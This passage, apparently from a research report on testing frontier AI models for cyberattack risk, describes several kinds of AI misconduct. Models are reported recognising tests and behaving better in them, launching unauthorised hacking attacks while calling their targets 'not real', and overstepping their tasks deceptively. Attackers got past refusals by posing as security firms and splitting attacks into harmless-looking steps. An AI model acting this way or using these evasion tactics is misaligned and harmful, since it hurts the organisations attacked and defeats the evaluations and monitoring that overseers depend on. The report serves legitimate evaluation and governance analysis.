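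Järviniemi and colleagues searched the models' written reasoning for statements that the tool outputs were fabricated and for mentions of a possible test of conduct. Statements that the outputs were fabricated appeared in 89% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, 24% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and fewer than 10% of the other models'. The possibility of a test of conduct came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs, but far more often in those of the newer Anthropic models, which attacked much less.

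This leaves improved training and awareness of the test as possible explanations for the newer models' better results, and XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over which was the cause. Anthropic's September assessment offers some evidence for training. The company trained one copy of an intermediate version of Mythos 5 with more exercises in respecting boundaries. That copy averaged about 2.8 on a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, while the released Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1.

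Both models had the same starting point, so the extra exercises probably helped. But Anthropic measured the improvement in simulations too, and the exercises may also have made the model better at spotting tests of its conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the fall in attacks to better alignment, which seems right given their data.

Astra's result is hard to interpret for the opposite reason. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that, in tests before its public release, Astra took part in such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. It tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs. If Astra called the tool outputs fabricated in 89% of runs, its attack rate in those runs must have been between about 24% and 36%. In the remaining 11%, which most resemble real use, the rate could have been anything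 from 0 to 100%.

More runs would not solve this problem, because they would only narrow the confidence interval around the rate measured in the test. Suppose a model recognises the test in 90% of runs and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 5% of the rest. The tester will measure a misbehaviour rate of about 0.5%. With 15 bad runs out of 3,000, the 95% interval would be roughly 0.3% to 0.8%. If the model never suspects a test in real use, the true rate there is 5%, well outside that interval.

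Counting only the runs in which the model voices no suspicion of being tested is unreliable, because models do not write down everything that affects their behaviour. Mythos 5 raised the idea that the exercise was a test of alignment unprompted in 2% of runs, but when the investigators asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it gave that explanation in 45% of its answers. The question may have suggested some of those answers, so the true level of awareness is uncertain.

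Testers also cannot dismiss an attack just because the model said that nothing was real. A model that attacks whenever it believes its target is imaginary is dangerous if it is often wrong about that. Mythos 5, for example, said that a real maintainer was not real. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure showing that models expressed a belief that they were in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic from actual use. They recommend treating misconduct in a simulation as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings are fake.

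### The same model in a released product

The software around the model can also differ between testing and use. Given the more than hundredfold drop that OpenAI saw in some tests with its production software, a laboratory that runs a model without that software may measure the model's behaviour accurately and still be wrong about the product by a factor of a hundred.

Testing the product directly removes this difference, but the rate may then be too low to measure without many runs. Suppose a model attacks infrastructure in 20% of laboratory runs and 0.2% of runs with the production software. Fifteen laboratory runs would have a 96% chance of including at least one attack, compared with 3% for fifteen runs with the production software. Supporting a claim that the production rate was below 0.2% would take about 1,500 runs without an attack.

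## What use after release says about earlier tests

After releasing a model, its developer can compare how it behaves in use with what the tests suggested. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude to break into organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

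The attackers connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to ordinary open-source hacking tools. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a flaw, exploit it and explore the network behind it. A person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based partly on the volume and speed of its requests. People still made the important decisions: they chose the targets, approved each escalation and decided which data to steal.

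Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It often overstated its findings, and sometimes claimed to have credentials that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check everything. A capture-the-flag grader rejects a false flag, but the score doesn't measure how much time a real attacker would lose to false claims.

Anthropic does not say which Claude model the group used, so readers cannot compare the campaign with the cyber results in a particular system card, the developer's report on a model's tests. They can still make a rough comparison with results on AISI's ranges. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic was still testing in January 2026, completed at most 22 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones, one of those ranges. The attackers must have used an older model, yet they got into several real organisations.

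The attackers had people to check the agent's work and about 30 targets to try, so they could succeed somewhere even if most attempts failed. Some of the real networks may also have been easier than the test range. An agent's failure to finish a range alone is therefore weak evidence that attackers cannot use the agent successfully.

The attackers got round Claude's refusals by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and splitting the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. A safeguard test made up of single, openly harmful requests would not have measured resistance to these tactics.

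### Misuse found in 2026

By September 2026, criminals and lone activists had adopted the same way of working, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Public tools such as PentAGI, one of the systems Conde and colleagues tested, now provide much of the software the espionage group had to build.

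One group, whose operators included two Chinese undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations. It also had Claude search continuously for flaws in security products, and one of its automated workflows found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. A Russian espionage group used agents to test its malware against security products and rebuild it until it went undetected. A laboratory test with fixed defences and no chance to prepare against them would underestimate an attacker who works this way.

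A broader sample suggests that most attackers use AI for narrower tasks. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. About two-thirds of the accounts used Claude to develop malware, but only 54, or 6.5%, used it to move between machines inside a network.

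Cyber ranges put a lot of weight on moving through networks, which few of these attackers did, but those few were among the most dangerous. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, Claude's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The 54 accounts that moved through networks averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall. The espionage group from 2025 scored 100, although it used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk users. It stood out because its agents linked the stages of an attack together, which supports testing long attacks as a whole as well as individual skills.

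The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. For example, half of all malicious accounts might have been higher-risk throughout, with Anthropic always catching 20% of the others. If it went from catching 10% of the higher-risk accounts to catching 25%, their share of caught accounts would rise from 33% to 56% even if attackers' behaviour did not change.

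Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, and says the models' safeguards greatly reduce their ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. This finding is consistent with the red-teaming of Fable 5, in which experts found some narrow jailbreaks but no universal one. However, Fable 5 had been publicly available for less than three months by the end of August, and attackers could use the Opus models instead. The strength of this evidence also depends on what share of malicious campaigns Anthropic's monitoring detects. If it detects half, finding none rules out five or more with 95% confidence. If it detects one in ten, as many as 28 could have gone unnoticed at the same confidence level.

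### What the alignment tests missed

Use can also reveal misconduct that no user requested. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview's alignment for 24 hours before letting its staff use the model widely as an agent. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the company acknowledged that the most concerning behaviours appeared only later, in monitored internal use. Long runs on connected systems had been hard to test in so short a time. The institute argues that developers should rely mainly on staged release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. The case shows the value of monitoring, but it gives little evidence of what a review longer than 24 hours would have found.

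Mythos 5 provides a clearer example of people misreading a test result. Anthropic trained two versions of the model, one with exercises in respecting boundaries and one without. The version without the exercises did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier runs. Anthropic chose this version because employees found it much more usable.

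Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusual misalignment. More testing might have confirmed that the difference was real, but it would not necessarily have shown how badly the model could behave. Anthropic had never given its models a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs both that it was real and that it was simulated. Earlier system cards had described milder forms of the same reckless and biased behaviour, so the tests had identified the type of problem but not how serious it could become.

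### Release to selected defenders

Developers can also give a model to a small group before deciding whether to release it more widely. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic offers its Mythos models by invitation for defensive security work, and OpenAI has a trusted-access scheme for cybersecurity. Guru and colleagues say Anthropic uses Glasswing to study its most capable model's offensive abilities and design safeguards before attackers can use the model. They describe Mythos Preview as nearly as good as the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting flaws.

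Defenders can provide evidence that testers can't get from a cyber range. They run the agent on real software, can confirm whether the flaws it reports are genuine, and may notice if it exceeds its instructions during ordinary work.

Glasswing participants are a poor guide to how attackers would behave. They have permission to test their systems, do not need to hide, and have little reason to try to defeat the safeguards. iTnews reports that Mythos 5 comes without the safety classifiers built into Fable 5, so even years of trouble-free use under Glasswing would not show whether those classifiers work. Because Anthropic selects the participants, a clean record limits how much misuse to expect from people like them, but not from the public.

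Attackers may also try to gain access through a trusted organisation. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who tried more than a dozen ways of reaching an unreleased Claude model. A campaign from the same infrastructure attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. Every attempt to reach the model failed. If the attacker had stolen a participant's access key, the activity would have appeared under that participant's name, as happened when a political activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen keys.

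### How unlikely is it in ordinary use?

After the test incidents in the summer of 2026, AISI said there was "no clear indication of similar activity outside of testing scenarios", and Anthropic said such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use. Neither statement is based on a published search of customers' records.

iTnews reports that by August AISI had scanned about 40,000 transcripts, but these came from its own past evaluations. AISI also said it could not yet tell how likely the behaviour was elsewhere, so its statement means only that it had not seen any. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts was much larger, but the company lists red-team tests, evaluations, training and logs of subagents, without mentioning customer conversations. Finding only four serious incidents in those records does not give a rate for customers' use.

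Anthropic pointed out that ordinary users do not ask for cyberattacks. It also ran its product safeguards on the transcripts of three incidents. The cyber classifiers for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 all flagged the opening instructions, within the first 7,000 tokens. When given only the models' actions, they still flagged more than 40% of turns, and one flagged turn is enough to end a session.

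Auto mode, another safeguard in Claude Code, checks actions before the agent takes them. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic suggests the research model's run looked like a normal hacking exercise, which auto mode is supposed to allow.

These results suggest that the safeguards would have stopped most of this misconduct. They are less reassuring about an agent that starts on an innocent task and later does something harmful, because there would be nothing in its opening instructions for a cyber classifier to flag. As AISI says, the public cannot use the configuration it tested, but Glasswing participants also use Mythos 5 without the classifiers.

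Some evidence from training suggests the problem extends beyond hacking. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive on a simulated website or application and excused it on the grounds that nothing was real. For example, it guessed large numbers of passwords and reset other people's accounts. Anthropic says these cases were concentrated in a subset of computer-use tasks, some of which had no working solution. At the same rate, a million tasks would include about 250 such cases, but the rate in real use could be much higher or lower, depending partly on how often users set impossible tasks.

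Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers catastrophic harm from misalignment less likely in customers' use than in the company's own. However, it rates Anthropic as only "somewhat likely" to prevent such harm in customers' use, compared with "likely" for most internal threats. Lesser harms, such as an agent creating a fake account to finish a task, could be common without affecting the report's assessment of catastrophic harm.

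### What monitoring leaves out

Misuse reports cover only the attackers a developer catches, and some are much easier to catch than others. The 2025 espionage campaign attracted attention because it went on for so long. But one criminal group Anthropic describes went from first access to bulk data theft at a software company within hours. Such attacks may be over before anyone has enough evidence to connect the requests. Anthropic also says it chose its 2026 cases because they were notable rather than typical, so we can't tell from them how common each kind of attack is.

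A developer also sees only the part of an attack that uses its own model. The activist with the stolen keys, for instance, compared findings from several AI models. Other companies' records can fill some of the gaps. In July 2026, Microsoft independently described how the Russian group had attacked people through hotel Wi-Fi, an operation that Anthropic had seen from the attackers' side.

Counts of successful misuse are hard to interpret without the number of attempts, which developers rarely publish. Suppose successful campaigns double in a year while attempts increase fivefold. Each attempt would be 60% less likely to succeed, so the safeguards would have become more effective, but a report that gave only the number of successes would suggest the opposite. The 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied have the same limitation. They are a subset of the accounts Anthropic banned, chosen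 because investigators knew enough about them, so they can't be used to estimate what share of attackers succeeded.

Reports from different periods are hard to compare because both the models and the monitoring change. After the 2025 campaign, Anthropic improved its classifiers and expanded its detection of new attack patterns. Later reports may contain more cases because Anthropic recognised more of them, or fewer because its safeguards stopped attacks earlier. A rise or fall in cases would not by itself show whether the original tests were accurate.

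When people download a model and run it on their own computers, the developer cannot monitor them in any of these ways. It also cannot ban them or withdraw the model, the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from every customer in June 2026. An attacker whom Anthropic bans can switch to a downloaded model and disappear from Anthropic's reports, so a fall in detected misuse may only mean that attackers have moved to other models.

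## How test results become a release decision

Developers have no evidence from use when they decide whether to release a model. Anthropic and OpenAI first published policies for this decision in 2023, and according to the Frontier Model Forum, every member company now has one that covers cyberattacks. Most of the policies set thresholds, capability levels at which the company promises stronger safeguards. The company has to make a yes-or-no judgment about whether a model has reached a threshold, using results that vary between runs, so the outcome depends heavily on how sure it has to be.

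### What triggers stronger safeguards

The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic's policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Anthropic covers cyberattacks in a separate compliance framework, which a Californian law required it to publish. The table's wording for Anthropic and Google comes from the Frontier Model Forum's comparison.

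| Company and level | Cyber capability | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Have safeguards in place before release, and before large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI, Critical | Builds attacks on unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
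| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Reduce the risk to an acceptable level and write a safety case |
| Anthropic, cyber operations | Significantly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks | Assess the model under the separate compliance framework |

None of these definitions includes a success rate, a number of runs or a confidence level. Suppose a model crosses a threshold if it completes a certain cyber range in at least half of its runs. A model with a true success rate of 60% would stay below it in about 17% of ten-run tests, but only about 2% of hundred-run tests. Two companies could therefore apply the same threshold to the same model and reach different conclusions.

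A margin below the threshold would protect against some of these errors. Google sets "alert thresholds", meant to warn it when a model may reach the real threshold before the next full assessment. It can change them if models improve faster than expected. It can also raise an alert threshold that a model has already crossed, if it judges the model still far from the real threshold and the risk acceptable. That is sensible if the original figure was too cautious, but it also lets the company change the alert threshold after seeing the result.

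Anthropic's policy once set a sixfold buffer in scale between a tested model and a dangerous one. Anthropic dropped the number in October 2024 because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. In a review that year, it admitted that the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that some tests had left out basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which the model makes several attempts and the tester counts the best (Anthropic, 2026). It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The policy now calls for a "strong argument" that the risk is low, which is more flexible than a number but harder for an outsider to check.

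The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers have not agreed on how much evidence is needed to show that a model has crossed a threshold. Several threshold definitions also depend on words such as "significant" or "meaningful", so companies have to judge for themselves what counts.

A company can avoid some of the difficulty of measuring whether a model has crossed a risk threshold by acting as though it has. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (December 2025) reported that OpenAI was planning as if every new model could reach its "High" threshold. Its models' score on a capture-the-flag test had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November, so waiting for a precise measurement would have left little time to prepare.

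The same approach has much greater consequences at the Critical level, where OpenAI's framework calls for a halt. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, but it continued to develop the model under those controls. The framework's definitions describe what a Critical model can do but don't specify what OpenAI must do about a model that might be Critical. On August 18 the company also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), and said it was preparing a new version of the framework.

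### What official guidance asks for

Companies can use the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. METR, the evaluator that took part in the Hugging Face investigation, based its sample policy, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), mainly on the code. The policy commits an imaginary developer to strong elicitation, safety margins, and tests that others can reproduce. The developer would run lighter tests throughout development, for example whenever effective computing power doubles, and a full assessment before release. It would normally repeat the full assessment on its best model at least every six months.

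METR notes that the code does not prescribe the risk tiers themselves, so each company has to define its own. For cyberattacks, METR suggests a tier for agents that can solve, "with 50% reliability", challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours, at no more than the cost of hiring the expert. This definition is more precise than any of the companies' definitions in the table, but it leaves open how many runs or tasks should support the 50% and how many tokens the agent may use.

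The token limit could decide the outcome. By AISI's estimates, the best models would be well past METR's tier with 50 million tokens per task, but not clearly past it with 2.5 million. As of May 2026, AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, so the 50% figure would have depended on a handful of tasks no matter how many runs were done.

In the United States, NIST published two relevant guides in early 2026. Its draft *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* advises testers to report the statistical uncertainty in their results. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on all the similar questions the benchmark represents. Both guides are voluntary, and neither sets a level of performance at which a developer should withhold a model.

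### Arguing that an agent can't do it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The simplest kind for a hacking agent is an inability argument, in which the agent is judged safe because it lacks the skill to do serious harm. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) give a template for this kind of argument in *Safety case template for frontier AI*.

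The developer starts with the claim that the agent's cyber capabilities do not pose an unacceptable risk, and breaks it down into smaller claims that evidence can support. It lists risk models, which are the ways the agent could cause serious harm, such as helping a novice break into a company's network. For each risk model, it chooses proxy tasks, which are safer and easier to test than a real attack but require the same skills. It then specifies the test conditions, including the agent's tools and budget, and reports the results. An agent that could carry out the attack should be able to do the proxy tasks, so if the agent fails them, the developer concludes that it can't carry out the attack.

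Variation between runs weakens the last step most directly, because ten failures at a proxy task are compatible with a success rate as high as 26%. The developer also has to decide how many attempts an attacker would make. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker has at most a 5% chance of any success, a tester needs about 58 runs without a success for every attempt the attacker can make. For an attacker who can make 100 attempts, that is about 5,800 runs of a single task.

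Variation between runs affects the earlier steps too. An agent that always fails within the fixed test budget might sometimes succeed with a larger one. Proxy tasks are chosen on the assumption that an agent capable of the real attack would also succeed at them, but an agent that gets stuck on the route a proxy requires might find another route on a real network. But a single genuine success at a proxy task is enough to defeat the argument.

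The best models now succeed on many of the available tests too often for developers to argue that the models' limitations make them safe to release. GPT-6.2 Astra completed AISI's hardest cyber range in all 12 of its runs. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had so far made them safe to release, but that it would soon have to depend on safeguards instead. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it has released, and it put safeguards on Fable 5.1, the version for general use.

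Inability arguments can also become unconvincing before a model clearly crosses a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research. But it said that confidently ruling out that the model had reached the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a separate report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work.

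In an argument from safeguards, the developer accepts that the model is dangerous without them and tries to show that attackers cannot easily get past them, or that the model won't misbehave of its own accord. Variation in the model's skill matters less than how often a jailbreak works or the model oversteps its instructions, because the developer no longer claims that the attack would fail. Both events may be rare, and attackers can make successful jailbreaks more common by looking for new ones. The argument also covers only the model with its safeguards in place, so it no longer holds if someone steals the model or the developer lets a customer use it without the classifiers.

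Under Google's framework, if Google finds that a model has not reached a threshold, it treats the risk as acceptable. If the model has reached a critical threshold, Google has to write a safety case. A model just below the threshold may be almost as dangerous as one just above it, and a few runs in which a model happens to perform poorly could put it below the threshold, where Google needs much less evidence.

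### Two versions of Mythos 5

Anthropic faced this kind of decision when it chose between two versions of Mythos 5. It had trained the first version partly on tasks altered to make them impossible, where the model earned a reward only if it accepted failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic was unsure of the quality of these tasks and had little evidence that they helped and weak evidence that they made the model lazy. It left them out of the second version, which also learned not to ask unnecessary questions.

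Anthropic released the second version, which employees preferred, although it had done slightly worse in alignment tests. Anthropic had judged that the difference was within the "run-to-run variance" it had seen before. It now regards leaving out the exercises as a mistake.

Anthropic does not say whether it meant variation between test runs or between training runs. Repeating the tests would have reduced the variation between test runs. Two models trained in the same way can also turn out differently, which would have made it hard to tell whether the missing exercises had caused the lower score. That was not a good reason to ignore the score when choosing between two particular models, because the choice depended on which model was better, whatever the cause of the difference.

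If Anthropic meant test runs, the result still didn't show that the versions were equally safe. Suppose one version misbehaves in 2% of runs and the other in 3%. With 300 runs of each, a standard significance test would detect the difference only about 12% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,800 runs of each. A developer that treats every undetected difference as zero will often accept a model with a 50% higher rate of misbehaviour, and could repeat the mistake with each new model.

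More runs of the same tests might not have been enough, because they did not cover the situation that caused the trouble. At release, Anthropic rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. In Anthropic's later simulation of a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about twice as often as Opus 4.8. Thirty runs of each model in that simulation would have been enough to detect a gap that large more than 90% of the time.

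The evidence of benefit was much clearer, because employees could tell at once which version they preferred. Decision-makers can easily favour a large, obvious benefit over a small, uncertain increase in risk, even if the risk matters more. Anthropic says it increasingly puts alignment first and will not accept this sort of compromise in more powerful models.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made the opposite choice a little over two months after the summer's first incidents came to light. It dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), published on September 28. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within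 its authorised tasks.

These findings concern propensity, whereas the cyber thresholds in OpenAI's framework describe capability, so a model does not become High or Critical by being more deceptive. The decision shows that a company may hold back a model for reasons its cyber thresholds do not cover, so outsiders cannot use those thresholds to predict when it will.

Shelving a model can also be a mistake if the bad results were due to chance, but that mistake usually does less harm and is easier to correct. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and in December it had the lowest cheating rate of the 20 models in Gray Swan's comparison. That doesn't prove the delay made the released model safer, because the comparison did not include GPT-6.1 Astra.

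### Can testing find every failure?

Anthropic says it missed the problems with Mythos 5 because reliably finding every failure before release "remains an unsolved problem". A model can encounter far more situations than anyone can test. Anthropic expects the problem to get worse, because more capable models may recognise tests, get around monitors, or take actions too sophisticated to simulate. It therefore also uses monitors that can stop a run in progress.

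This failure was easier to foresee than most. Anthropic had described milder forms of the behaviour in earlier system cards. In April 2026, it also stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems that included cheating and broken tasks. It had good reason to test what a persistent hacking agent would do with a task it could not finish. Besides adding such an exercise, Anthropic is extending its tests to runs of thousands of turns and to several agents working together.

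Engineers who verify computer chips and self-driving cars recommend a more systematic way of finding such gaps. They list the features of a situation that could affect the system's behaviour, generate random test cases for each combination of features, and record how often the system fails in each. For an AI agent, the features might include who gave an instruction, whether it conflicts with another instruction, whether the action is reversible, and how long the agent has been working. The results show where the agent fails and which combinations nobody has tested. After fixing a problem, the developer tests the fix on new cases from the same combination, because replaying a known incident would show only whether the agent had stopped making that particular mistake.

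Testing every combination could be affordable on a small scale. If the four features have three, four, two and three possible values, there are 72 combinations. Three hundred runs of each without a failure would show, with 95% confidence for each combination, that its failure rate is below 1%. At $10 a run, the 21,600 runs would cost $216,000. They would be more informative than 21,600 runs of the company's existing tests, because a low average couldn't hide a high failure rate in one combination.

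The number of combinations grows quickly, though. Four more features with three values each would raise it to 5,832 and the cost to about $17.5 million. Engineers can test fewer combinations, but then they have to decide which to leave out. They also can't list features that nobody has thought of. Anthropic might have included impossible tasks without thinking to combine them with mixed signs that the internet was real. The method also offers little protection against a model that recognises the tests and behaves well in all of them.

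### Slowing down, or keeping models internal

If developers cannot find every failure in time, they could slow down. Anthropic distinguishes between a company deciding on its own to put safety before speed and an agreement that slows the whole field. It has made some of these decisions on its own, including when it put a freeze on training environments and when it temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some of its senior leaders and many of its employees have signed a letter calling for more coordination across the field.

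Anthropic is unwilling to promise to pause alone. It argues in its Responsible Scaling Policy that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that earlier, stricter versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. The current version commits it to delay its most capable models mainly when it has a clear lead, or when all its competitors can make strong arguments for safety.

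This is a serious objection to one company pausing alone, but every company can make it, and if they all do, nobody slows down. It doesn't apply to an agreement that binds all of them. The difficulty with such an agreement is verifying that no company is secretly continuing. Anthropic supports such an agreement and wants it to be verifiable.

Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI favour continuing to develop the strongest models but keeping them inside the company, according to Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026). This would prevent the public from misusing the models and give the company longer to study each one before deciding whether to release it.

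Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Keeping it internal may also put it beyond outside scrutiny. Scanlon and Egan write in CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) that the US government has no oversight of what internal models can do, and that these models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. They want the government to extend its existing AI oversight framework to powerful internal models and to require companies to report incidents involving them. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026 would make reporting significant incidents mandatory.

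OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability, whereas Google's requires safeguards against misuse only for external release. Waiting until external release makes sense if the danger is a malicious customer, but an agent that attacks other companies of its own accord can do so during internal use.

### Does the law cover tests?

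Companies already have some legal duties to explain how they test. California requires frontier developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's framework under that law and its public summary for the EU's code of practice.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%…* (2026). In December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents under test had broken into other organisations' systems.

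It is unclear whether the AI Act applies to those tests. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) says that some lawyers believe they fall under an exemption for research. The Act does not cover research, testing or development on a model before the developer puts it on the market. Legislators included the exemption because a model nobody can use should not be able to harm anyone, and because they did not want to burden research.

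There are also arguments against applying the exemption. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and these agents reached real companies. The developers could reply that they had intended to run simulations, and that an accident does not turn a simulation into a real-world test. METR also quotes the Commission's guidelines, which say that a model's lifecycle begins at the start of its main training run and that the provider must assess systemic risks continuously from then on. If a provider's duties cover that whole period, they presumably include the tests that measure the risks. The exemption is also a weaker defence for the few OpenAI agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, because that model was already a public product.

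If the lawyers are right about the exemption, the Commission could not use the AI Act to penalise a developer for attacks by an unreleased model during a test, when its safeguards are usually switched off. Other laws, including those against hacking, would still apply.
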